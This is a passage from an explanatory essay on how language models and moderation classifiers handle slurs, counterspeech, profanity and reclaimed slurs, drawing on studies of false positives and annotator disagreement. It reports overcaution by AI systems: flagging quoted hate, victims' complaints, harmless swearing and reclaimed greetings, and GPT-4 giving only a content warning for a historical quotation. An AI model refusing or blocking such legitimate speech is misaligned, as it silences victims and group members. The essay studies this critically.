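Stereotypes can also survive safety training, and they are closer to slurs than survey questions about values are. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) gave models several kinds of task and scored how strongly their answers favoured stereotypes, with 0.5 meaning no bias. Safety-trained models avoided stereotypes when a task looked like a bias test but relied on them in less obvious tasks. Two versions of Grok-4.1, which rarely refused, averaged above 0.82 across the tasks. An assistant needs to know a stereotype to explain an insult based on it, but in these models that knowledge also influenced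 other answers.

### How safety-trained models handle hate speech

If refusal training destroyed knowledge of abuse, models with more refusal training should be worse at detecting hate speech. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared heavily aligned models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety alignment. The aligned models did better, classifying 69.0% of examples correctly compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones. An earlier version of the study had put the aligned models at 78.7%. All the models had serious trouble with irony, so refusal training can't be the only cause of that weakness.

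The direction of the difference is evidence against large-scale erasure, but Selvaganapathy and Nasim warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety alignment. They tested the models as people deploy them, in some cases with a political persona, and such models can differ in ways other than safety alignment. None of the studies described here ran a before-and-after test, which would use versions of one model from successive training stages, as Zahraei and colleagues did with OLMo, and ask each version to define slurs, name their targets and rank their severity.

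Evidence of misapplied knowledge is easier to find. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) described older chat models as excessively sensitive in detecting implicit hate speech. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found errors in both directions when three open models labelled social media posts. Zephyr labelled 72.9% of offensive posts harmless but wrongly flagged only 3.1% of harmless ones. Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of harmless posts in the test for hate speech. None of the four kinds of prompt Kotte tried corrected all three models.

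A badly placed cutoff for labeling posts offensive could explain much of Zephyr's failure. Suppose the model gives each post an internal score for offensiveness, and the scores of harmless and offensive posts form two bell curves of equal width. Zephyr's error rates would then put its cutoff 1.87 standard deviations above the average harmless post and 0.61 above the average offensive one, so the two averages would be 1.26 standard deviations apart. A cutoff halfway between them would catch nearly three quarters of the offensive posts and wrongly flag just over a quarter of the harmless ones. Zephyr may therefore be much better at distinguishing offensive posts from harmless ones than its labels suggest. Kotte didn't compare the models with versions from before their safety training, so something other than that training may have misplaced the cutoff.

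A model can also judge a post by the wrong features. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues) found that models did worse on hateful text without profanity and on harmless text with it. Moving the cutoff for flagging text can't correct both mistakes, because lowering it to catch more of the hateful text would also flag more of the harmless text.

Writing counterspeech, or replies to hateful speech, requires a model to understand an insult well enough to argue against it. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reply to posts from a white supremacist forum. For half the replies, they added a four-sentence safety instruction that told the model, among other things, to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". Volunteers rated a sample of the replies for cogency, meaning how much supporting argument they gave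 and how logical it was.

Replies written with the instruction scored 3.04 out of 5 for cogency, compared with 3.38 for those written without it. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the two sets almost equally safe. The difference in cogency was largest, 2.78 compared with 3.53, when the model had to answer a whole post without a hint about which part to attack. In one example, a post described Black people as uncivilised. The reply written with the instruction called the post harmful and appealed for a more just society. The reply written without it said that science doesn't support the claim and that civilisation comes from culture and cooperation.

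Bonaldi and colleagues tested an instruction, not refusal training, and they chose this version of Mistral because they knew of no safety training in it. Their experiment therefore can't show what such training would do, but it is an unusually clear case of blocking. The model's weights were the same with and without the instruction, so the instruction couldn't have erased any knowledge, and leaving out four sentences was enough to get the better arguments.

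## Telling mention from use in content moderation

Suppose the user posts the colleague's message online and adds, "My colleague sent me this today. Nobody should have to put up with it." An automatic filter may delete the post because it contains the colleague's slur. Counterspeech often repeats part of the hateful speech it answers. Reporters covering a hate crime trial and victims describing what someone shouted at them also have to repeat words they object to.

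*HateCheck* draws on interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, several of whom raised the problem of telling mention from use. One said that people quote someone to call that person out, "but that will get picked up by the system". *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes entering a quotation from a Malcolm X speech into GPT-4 in September 2023. GPT-4 produced a content warning and nothing about the speaker or the speech, but it gave an explanation when shown a screenshot of the same quotation.

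Some platforms protect counterspeech in their written rules. In 2023, TikTok exempted counterspeech that doesn't harass anyone, and Facebook advised publishers on how to word theirs so that its systems wouldn't label it as hate. To apply such rules automatically, a platform needs software that can distinguish people attacking a group from people objecting to the attack.

### Hateful statements and expert replies

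Gligorić and colleagues conducted the founding study of how well language models tell mention from use. They took pairs of texts from existing datasets, each made up of a hateful or false statement and a reply to it. In one pair, the statement claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces that charge to medieval stereotypes. Human experts wrote the replies to hateful statements. Across 1,826 pairs, including those about misinformation, the longest word sequence shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

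The researchers tested whether models could tell if a text used hateful language or only mentioned it and, as a second task, whether they could tell if the text was hateful. They gave both tasks to GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, and only the second to Perspective and two older classifiers.

| System | Mentions taken for uses | Counterspeech labelled hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
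| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 18.0% | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| RoBERTa | – | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | – | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | – | 24.4% | 77.8% |

GPT-4 misclassified a fifth of the mentions as uses but labelled fewer than a tenth of the counterspeech replies as hateful, so it must have labelled some replies as not hateful even though it misclassified them as uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified fewer mentions than GPT-4 but labelled slightly more of the replies as hateful.

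Within each model, though, errors on the first task predicted errors on the second. When GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use, it wrongly flagged the reply as hateful or as misinformation 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it recognised the mention. Most of the evidence for this link comes from misinformation. For hate speech alone, GPT-4's rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Some replies may also be harder to read, which would cause errors on both tasks even if neither error caused the other.

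The pairs may make the distinction look easier than it is. Experts wrote the replies carefully, and the hateful statements are blunt, so a model could often separate them by tone. A furious reply from the person under attack would be a harder test.

### Quotation marks and targeted groups

GPT-4 labelled 28.6% of the replies with quotation marks hateful, compared with 7.2% of those without, even though quotation marks ought to help a model recognise a mention. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially severe, because the marks distance them from it. If so, the severity of the quoted words causes the errors, and removing the marks wouldn't help.

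The percentages come from a tiny sample, with two errors in seven replies with quotation marks and six in 83 without. If GPT-4's eight errors had fallen at random among the 90 replies, at least two would have been in those seven about 12% of the time. The misinformation results are stronger evidence of the same pattern, with error rates of 25.0% with quotation marks and 9.8% without (p = 0.027).

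Errors also varied with the group under attack. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies that opposed hatred of Jews. The rate was 9.1% for people of colour, 4.8% for Muslims, 2.2% for LGBT+ people, 1.2% for women, 0.8% for migrants and zero for disabled people. A rate of 0.8% is too low to come from 90 replies, so this comparison must cover more of the dataset.

A model that readily flags anything about a group will also catch more real hatred of that group. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 98% of the hateful statements about Jews and wrongly flagged 14.2% of the replies, while for migrants it caught only 54% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. The tradeoff isn't inevitable, since the same model caught 96% of the hateful statements about disabled people and wrongly flagged only 4% of the replies.

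### Teaching the distinction in the prompt

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by changing GPT-4's instructions. The full version of their prompt defines use and mention and states that quoting hate speech to answer it is not hateful. It includes five worked examples, each with a decision on whether the hateful language is used or mentioned, followed by a label for the text. Finally, it instructs the model to reason step by step in the same way.

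With this prompt, GPT-4 labelled 1.6% of the counterspeech as hateful, down from 8.9%. It caught 77.6% of the hateful statements, down from 80.0%. Either the examples or the written rule alone reduced false positives to just over 5%, with almost no loss of detection.

Whether the prompt is worth using depends partly on the ratio of hateful posts to counterspeech replies. Out of 1,000 of each, the prompt would save about 73 replies and miss about 24 more hateful posts. On a platform with more than about three hateful posts for every reply, the extra misses would outnumber the saved replies. A moderator might still prefer the prompt if deleting a victim's reply is worse than missing another hateful post.

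On the misinformation task, the same remedy reduced detection more in a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its false positives fell by 73%, but it also caught 27% fewer of the false claims.

The experiment doesn't show why the prompt works. It may help GPT-4 recognise mentions, or GPT-4 may already have recognised many of them but flagged them because the original prompt didn't say they were allowed. That prompt described hateful content as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" and didn't mention quotation. People who label training data often get even less guidance. Gligorić and colleagues cite a typical question, whether a text *contains* hateful language, and a text that quotes hateful language does contain it. A model trained on the answers would learn something close to the string rule.

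### Hate disguised as quotation

If a filter lets mentions through, hateful posters could disguise insults as mentions. Someone might write, "My grandfather always said [group]s were thieves, and he was rarely wrong," or post a long list of slurs under the heading "Words you must never say". Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can use mentions to hide their intentions and sometimes use counterspeech to harass political opponents.

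Their prompt partly guards against this because it exempts a mention only when the writer is arguing against the hate. The grandfather post mentions a claim and then endorses it, so it shouldn't qualify. The list of slurs is harder to judge because its heading condemns the words. The poster can defend the list as a warning while enjoying the insults, which fits Hom's idea of linguistic ventriloquism. A moderator would want to check the account's other posts, but a model that sees only one post can't.

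The same defence fails to protect some honest posts. Someone who writes "A man on the bus called me a [slur] this morning" isn't arguing against anything, and neither is a court reporter summarising the evidence. A rule that exempts all attributed speech would protect both, but it would also protect a bigot who attributes his own opinions to a friend.

The hateful statements in the test were open attacks, so the measured 2.4-percentage-point loss of detection doesn't show how well the prompt detects disguised hate. A better test would put the same hateful sentence into several frames, such as an approving quotation, a neutral report, a victim's complaint and a rebuttal. Moderators could then see which frames a model lets through, and how much hate it misses once posters know the rule.

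### Quoted hate from 2020 to 2026

*HateCheck* lets researchers compare older and newer systems on the same short sentences. It includes 173 sentences that quote hate to denounce it, such as "Statements like '[group]s are scum' are deeply hurtful." Another 141 refer to the hate less directly, and 100 contain harmless profanity, such as swearing about forgotten keys. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers quoted hate and harmless profanity in ten languages.

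In December 2020, Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 84.4% of the sentences that quoted hate, but only 2% of those with harmless profanity. A commercial rival, SiftNinja, wrongly flagged 20.2% of the quotations, but it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences. A filter that rarely flags anything will rarely flag counterspeech, so its error rate on quotations has to be read together with the share of hateful sentences it catches.

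*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) found little progress in three small open models. The models struggled most with sentences that quote hate to oppose it, such as one calling anybody who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Llama 3 8B had the best overall score on the tests but misjudged 93.75% of these sentences. The researchers take this as a sign that such models still rely on particular words or sentence structures.

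Melis and colleagues also varied the definition of hate speech in the prompt. When they added that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions don't count as hate speech, Mistral's errors on harmless but misleading sentences fell from 34.8% to 23.3%, but it also missed more hateful ones. Their exception didn't mention quotation, so a definition that does might reduce errors on counterspeech more.

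Newer models do much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models from Chinese companies on HateCheck in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quoted hate (15.6%).

In its explanations for these errors, MiniMax identified the hateful phrase as a quotation but still treated the text as hateful for repeating it. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they suggest that it could recognise a mention and was applying a stricter rule than HateCheck's. If so, more training in recognising quotations wouldn't correct the errors, but an explicit instruction to allow quotations might.

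High scores on HateCheck have limits as evidence. Its sentences have been public for years, so developers may have trained on them, as Melis and colleagues suspected of Llama 3. The HateCheck paper also warns that passing one of its tests shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The sentences average about nine words, so they don't test whether a model can handle a long post that quotes an insult, jokes about it and then half agrees with it.

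### Swearing mistaken for hate

Ye and colleagues show why it was too optimistic to read the first HateCheck results as evidence that the problem of harmless profanity was nearly solved. They sorted sentences by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity, then altered the profanity to see whether the models' answers changed.

Adding a swear word to the end of harmless sentences made the models wrongly flag many more of them, and the increase was greater for larger models. Adding a swear word to hateful sentences made little difference. Replacing the swear words in harmless sentences with a blank raised accuracy to nearly 100% for many models.

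Blanking out the swear words in hateful sentences made models miss more hate, but this result is harder to interpret because the altered sentences may no longer be hateful. In "F*** all [group]s," for example, the swear word expresses the hostility. Accuracy fell much less when a tag marked where the swear word had been.

They also tested the models on REACT, a collection of sentences about particular groups in several languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models saw no examples first. The annotators' column shows how often two people agreed.

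| Sentences | Annotators | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, no profanity | 92 | 13 | 58 | 57 | 74 | 77 |
| Hateful, profanity | 95 | 60 | 80 | 81 | 90 | 96 |
| Harmless, profanity | 86 | 95 | 77 | 92 | 77 | 83 |
| Harmless, no profanity | 96 | 100 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 97 |

All five systems detected hate much more easily when it came with swearing, and all were less accurate on harmless sentences that contained swearing. People also agreed least about harmless swearing, so some of the systems' errors there may be reasonable disagreements.

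HateCheck's examples of harmless profanity are mostly about lost keys and bad days. In REACT, a harmless sentence can combine a swear word with the name of a group, for example to praise the group enthusiastically. That combination is also common in real hate speech, which probably explains why models do worse on these sentences than on HateCheck's.

Specialised training doesn't reliably stop profanity from misleading a model. Ye and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard 3, which was trained for moderation, resists the influence of profanity better than general models do. It did on HateCheck, but on REACT it correctly classified only 77% of the harmless profane sentences, compared with 92% for Llama 3.1.

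Asking the models to reason first had mixed effects, and on HateCheck it made them more likely to flag harmless profanity. This may be because Ye and colleagues told the models to check first for profanity or offensive language, which draws attention to the misleading clue. Gligorić and colleagues instead directed GPT-4 to the writer's purpose by having it check first whether the hateful language was used or mentioned.

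### Identity terms and dialect

A group's name can mislead a classifier as much as a swear word can. In the first HateCheck results, Perspective wrongly flagged 46% of positive statements about groups, such as "I love immigrants," and a BERT model trained on a standard hate speech dataset wrongly flagged 78%.

Comparing error rates between groups can be misleading, because people write different things about different groups. Wang and Song avoided this by using 421 HateCheck sentences that exist in seven versions, identical except for the group. Once the wording was the same, most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared. Many of these differences came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

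Hy4 Preview still missed 8.3 percentage points more of the hateful statements about women than of identical statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash still missed 4.4 points more. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but called it hate speech when "trans people" replaced "women". Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly reduce either gap.

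Dialect causes a similar problem. Earlier research, cited by Gligorić and colleagues and by Wang and Song, found that classifiers flag African American English too often. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) trace such errors partly to the people who label the training data. If annotators mistake a friendly remark in an unfamiliar dialect for abuse, the classifier learns the same mistake.

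When classifiers misjudge swear words, identity terms, dialect or counterspeech, they rely on certain words instead of working out what the writer is doing. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that the errors over swear words, identity terms and dialect all reflect a poor grasp of use and mention, but that stretches the distinction too far. Someone who writes "The damn train is late again" is using the word "damn", and someone who writes in African American English is using the dialect. A model could recognise every quotation and still flag both.

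### Moderation models that read the rules

Platforms that still use Perspective need a replacement before it closes at the end of December. Jigsaw planned to stop handling access requests in February, offers no help moving to another service, and says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

An older classifier like Perspective learns what counts as toxic during training, so a platform with different rules may need new labelled examples and a new model. Many newer moderation models read a written policy along with each post. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists three that their developers trained to do this: two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes how Shieldstral can apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. For each post, it reads the full policy ten times and scores a different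 kind of violation each time. If no score reaches 0.5, the post stays up. Otherwise, it is labelled with the highest-scoring violation.

A model that can tell mention from use can only protect counterspeech if the policy does. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two sample policies for hate speech. One removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people, and allows slurs without that intent. The other removes any post that contains a slur, whatever the intent. Under the second policy, a model that understands the user's complaint about the colleague perfectly should still delete it. The standard hate speech policy for Google's ShieldGemma, which *Policy Over Purpose* describes, also names racial slurs, which makes it unclear how the model should treat acceptable mentions.

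Omissions from a policy can matter as much as its contents. Wang and Song gave their models a definition that protected people by national origin but didn't mention immigrants. Hy4 then missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught without the definition. Its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list. Similarly, if a platform's policy exempts "counterspeech" but doesn't mention news reports or victims' testimony, a model could wrongly flag them.

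These models score well overall, but their scores are a poor measure of how they handle quotation. *CoPE* (2025) reports that a small policy-reading model caught 93% of the hate speech in its developers' own test, and that 89% of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-4o caught 78%, but 97% of its flags were correct. The other 11% of CoPE's flags could be rude jokes, counterspeech or borderline insults, and a platform would need to know which.

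Detailed guidance doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) adds a "playbook" of more precise instructions, learned from labelled examples, to a short written policy. The playbook produced with Google's Gemini 4 Argon mentions counterspeech that condemns bigotry. On the task of sorting posts into hateful, offensive and normal, the average F1 score over the three categories was 68.35%. F1 is high only when a system both catches most of a category and flags little else. The false positive rate for hate speech across groups was still 16.8%.

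Past moderation decisions may help when written rules don't settle a case. Mazzoni and Failla gave two models, Jev and Laya, both the rules and similar posts that moderators had already judged. Jev generally improved, while Laya often just changed how many posts it flagged. A platform could use this method to show a model how its moderators had treated earlier posts that quoted slurs.

Mentions cause the same trouble when developers run hate detectors on an assistant's own answers. *DART* (2026) describes a method for training models to acknowledge differences between groups when they are relevant. Among the answers whose hate scores rose most after training, the share that were appropriate rose from 61.2% to 91.2%, but the share the detector flagged also rose, from 28.4% to 68.4%. Many of these answers had to name a group or repeat a harmful claim to refute it. When a stronger model reworded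 the answers, the detector still flagged 46.2%. A filter like this could block an assistant's good explanation of the colleague's message.

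## Reclaimed slurs

A gay man might write to his friends, "Happy Pride to all my fellow [slur]s!" He is referring to people with the word rather than quoting or discussing it, so he is using it on Saka's definition, but he demeans nobody. Under a rule that lets a model mention slurs but never use them, a moderation model would delete his greeting, and an assistant would refuse to help him write it.

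### An echo or a new meaning

The philosopher Claudia Bianchi argued in 2014 that a reclaimed slur keeps its insulting meaning and that the speaker echoes the insult to reject it. Irony often works this way. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour echoes a hopeful forecast to mock it. Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, retells Bianchi's example of two gay friends, Al and Bob, discussing a new colleague, Tom. Al says he is sure that Tom is a [slur]. He is echoing the social norm that gay people deserve contempt and showing that he finds it stupid or shameful.

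The account explains why outsiders usually can't use reclaimed slurs. Irony works only if listeners can tell that the speaker rejects the attitude the slur expresses, and belonging to the targeted group is strong evidence of that. A straight colleague might reject the attitude just as firmly, but anyone who overheard him could take the word as an insult. Bianchi allows exceptions for selected outsiders in settings where their rejection is clear.

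Al mocks a norm, but he also tells Bob that he thinks Tom is gay. Bianchi answers that Al commits himself to the claim he would have made with the neutral word and echoes only the contempt. Jeshion raised a harder problem in 2020. If each friendly use leaves the insulting meaning in place, the account doesn't explain how a word such as "queer" lost its insulting meaning for many speakers. Bianchi accepts that "queer" is no longer an echo and that widespread friendly use can change a word, but she doesn't describe how the change happens.

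Jeshion herself holds that a reclaimed slur becomes polysemous, gaining an additional sense as "mouse" did when people applied it to a computer device. She distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, as with "queer", members of the group express pride in belonging to it and publicly present the word as a suitable name, so outsiders may eventually use it too. In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, members express camaraderie in the face of oppression and do not intend outsiders to use the word.

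Anderson and Lepore had objected to such accounts. They argued that if a slur has a harmless sense, outsiders should be able to use it in that sense, just as anyone can use "mouse" to mean the computer device. Jeshion can answer that the insular sense expresses a shared experience of discrimination, which outsiders don't have.

Jusińska objects that Jeshion makes the reclamation of "queer" sound too sincere. Activists who handed out the flyer "Queers Read This" at New York's 1990 Pride parade wanted to confront people with their homophobia, so the word had to remain recognizable as an insult. In Jusińska's combined account, members of the targeted group first echo the insult, then identify themselves with that act of defiance, and a new meaning becomes established as others imitate them. Outsiders may adopt the new meaning, leave it alone or change it. "Queer" lost much of its defiance when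 the wider public adopted it as an umbrella term.

If Bianchi is right, a model has to detect irony by working out whose contempt the speaker is echoing and whether the speaker rejects it. "Happy Pride" and "my fellow" are good evidence of this in the greeting, but "I'm sure Tom is a [slur]" contains no such evidence. If Jeshion is right, the model has to pick the correct sense of an ambiguous word and, for an insular sense, determine whether the speaker belongs to the group. Spelling sometimes helps, since the friendly form of the n-word usually ends in "-a" rather than "-er". On Jusińska's account, the correct reading can also vary between communities and change over time, so a model trained mostly on older text might misread a word.

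### Disagreement within the targeted groups

Developers often ask members of a targeted group to label posts, assuming they know which uses are friendly. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, examined whether such members agree with one another. They chose 100 posts for each of three words, the n-word, the b-word (a slur for women) and the f-word (here a slur for gay men). Twenty-one people from the targeted groups completed the labeling, six to nine per word. They judged, among other things, whether each slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory and whom it was aimed at. They also decided whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the group, then that the author did not.

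The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the annotators disagreed, and Dₑ is how much they would have disagreed by chance, given how often they used each label. If pairs of annotators disagree 40% of the time and would disagree 50% of the time by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

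The table shows how much annotators agreed across all the questions and how often they wanted the post reported. The last two columns give the average gap between Perspective API's identity attack score and the share of annotators who would report the post, so a smaller number means a better match.

| Word | Alpha | Report if author is a member | Report if author is an outsider | Perspective gap, member | Perspective gap, outsider |
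|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.15 | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.06 | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Annotators agreed most about whether the b-word was derogatory, but alpha, the measure of agreement, was only 0.33. When they assumed that an outsider had written a post containing the n-word, alpha for whether to report it was −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

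Some of the disagreement came from the posts, which annotators saw without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation. One reader took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. A few posts used the f-word for cigarettes or the b-word for a dog. Personal history also contributed to the disagreement. One trans interviewee, whom the study counted as a member of the group targeted by the f-word, did not reclaim it because they thought it belonged more to gay men who aren't trans.

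Overall, Perspective's scores fitted the assumption that the author was an outsider (a gap of 0.22) better than the assumption that the author was a group member (0.30). The n-word accounts for most of the difference, because Perspective never scored a post containing it below 0.40. The two gaps were almost equal for the f-word, and the gap for a member was slightly smaller for the b-word.

Chance and colleagues also estimated when an annotator's decision to report a post depended on who wrote it. For the n-word, the decision depended on the author 23 percentage points more often in posts that discussed the slur than in posts that discussed identity. For the f-word, it did so 15 points less often. Quoting the n-word made this dependence 56 points more common. Some annotators may therefore accept a quotation of the n-word from a Black author but not from anyone else, in which case the rule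 "mention is allowed" is also too simple.

These estimates are shaky. The annotators decided for themselves which posts discussed or quoted a slur, and for the n-word their agreement on this was −0.03. The researchers mark the effects as statistically significant in their results table, but write elsewhere that their results are not significant because they had so little data. They recruited annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and don't claim that the findings apply more widely. But people with such similar professional backgrounds might be expected to agree more than the groups as a whole, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

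### The MultiPRIDE competition

Nineteen teams built classifiers to recognise reclaimed slurs for MultiPRIDE, a competition that Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. The organisers collected 4,983 social media posts containing words for LGBTQ+ people, and five annotators labelled each post as reclaimed or not. In one version of the task, the classifiers received only the post. In another, for Italian and Spanish, they also received the author's profile biography.

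| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Alpha | Organisers' baseline | Best, post only | Best, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 | – |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and other posts. The baseline column is for the version without biographies. Because reclaimed posts are rare, macro F1 can overstate how well a classifier identifies them. A program that labelled every English post "not reclaimed" would be right 91% of the time and get a macro F1 of about 0.48. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, report a macro F1 of 0.62 for English, but their system found only 32% of the reclaimed posts, and 70% of the posts it labelled reclaimed were not.

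No technique worked best in every part of the competition. The winning English system combined a database of reclaimed terms with Claude 4.5 Haiku, the only large language model to win any part of the competition. Smaller models trained for the task did better in Italian. The team with the best Italian score when biographies were used had expanded its training data by translating reclaimed examples from English and Spanish.

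In *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026) tripled their training set with machine translation. They report that choosing a separate cutoff for each language raised F1 by 2 to 5%, but their two entries still came last in English.

The high Italian scores may be partly due to shortcuts. Three forms of one Italian word appeared only in reclaimed posts, while 451 of the 456 posts with the neutral word "trans" were not reclaimed. A classifier could label many of these posts correctly from the word alone. The organisers also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and they warn that classifiers may rely on those words.

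Some English labels are doubtful as well. Annotators labelled one post as reclaimed, though its writer used a slur for trans people only as a nickname for a car part. The writer was friendly, calling trans people too fabulous for an abbreviation, but a word for a car part is not a reclaimed slur on either Bianchi's or Jeshion's account.

### Queer language and older detectors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested how much a speaker's identity affects whether a sentence is judged harmful. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 sentences with a gap for the slur, then filled the gaps using eight different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the results harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% harmful if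 not.

The difference in harm between group members' and outsiders' posts comes partly from the researchers' definition, which counted using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority as harmful only if an outsider did it. Even so, members' posts were more likely to be harmful when they applied the slur to somebody else, and outsiders' posts were less likely to be harmful when they quoted or discussed it.

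GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral did badly on sentences whose wording suggested that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, such as a joke that not every [slur] is a programmer and that "some of us are actually really dumb." The best F1 score for detecting harm in these sentences was 0.24. A high F1 would have been difficult because so few of them were harmful, but the mistakes were serious. Without extra guidance, about 95% of the sentences GPT-3.5 flagged were harmless. Across all the sentences by supposed group members, telling LLaMA 2 the author's identity and giving it four worked examples raised its F1 from 0.31 to 0.53. All three models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

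Detectors can also misjudge queer slang that contains no slur. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, covering more than 500 terms. One hate speech detector flagged 31.2% of them, and another flagged 7.8%. Some examples with expressions such as "throw shade" scored as high as those with reclaimed slurs. The detector with the lower error rate is part of the filter for Dolma, a collection of training text for language models, so its mistakes could remove harmless queer writing from the training data.

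A model can show little bias against queer people without knowing their slang. Veloso and colleagues compared small models trained on 25 mixtures of text. Models that scored as less biased tended to be worse at predicting the slang, with a correlation of −0.34, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.09). One possible reason is that text containing queer slang often contains stereotypes, so a model learns both. The bias score of a model with about a billion parameters fell after the researchers trained it further on their harmless examples.

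### Whether a model should infer who is speaking

Words such as "us" and "my fellow" are evidence that an author belongs to a group, but anyone can write them, and many posts contain nothing like them. When Veloso and colleagues asked volunteers whether an author belonged to the group, the volunteers agreed with the main annotator much less than they did about whether a sentence was harmful (0.22 versus 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement).

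Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to give a classifier information about who wrote each post. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community, based on the post and the author's biography. They then trained one network to predict these labels and combined it with another for detecting hate speech. On their development data, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while an ordinary classifier scored 0.90 and 0.67. The differences were not statistically significant, so adding the identity labels brought no measurable benefit.

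Other MultiPRIDE teams also had trouble using biographies. Most systems entered in both versions of the task did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. One team noted that many biographies contain only phrases such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". Someone who isn't openly gay is especially unlikely to include the information the classifier needs.

Even accurate guesses about users' sexual orientation would be risky, because a company that makes them creates a record that could expose users to a hostile employer, family or government. Tedeschini and Fasulo warn about privacy, consent and stereotyping, and used their labels only for training. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because it supports surveillance.

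The argument for inference is that ignoring identity isn't neutral. Perspective's scores for the n-word were far closer to what annotators wanted for outsiders, so Black users bore most of the errors. A platform can reduce this problem without guessing about individuals if it takes account of where a post appears. Let p be the share of a forum's users who belong to the group. With Dorn's figures, the chance that a sentence like those in the study is harmful would be

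0.155p + 0.824(1 − p)

The probability that a sentence containing a slur is harmful is 79% if 5% of users belong to the group the slur targets, but 22% if 90% do. The exact percentages mean little, because the calculation uses the study's definition of harm and assumes that members and outsiders are equally likely to write such a sentence. But the difference shows why a forum for gay men might sensibly have a more lenient default than a general news site, although a hostile visitor to the forum would benefit from that leniency too.

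Users can also tell an assistant who they are. If a woman writes, "I'm a lesbian, and my friends and I call ourselves [slur]s," the assistant can take her word for it in that conversation instead of guessing her identity from how she writes. She could be lying, but she would gain little from it if the assistant still refuses to write anything that demeans lesbians.

### Whether a model may repeat the word

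Suppose she then asks for a birthday toast to "the best [slur]s in town". Replacing her word with "lesbians" would change the tone and imply that something is wrong with how she describes herself. She will give the toast herself, so the assistant is acting as her ghostwriter, and her friends will hear the word from a member of the group. On both Bianchi's and Jeshion's accounts, the toast is an ordinary reclaimed use. Of the three rules, only the derogation rule would let the assistant write it.

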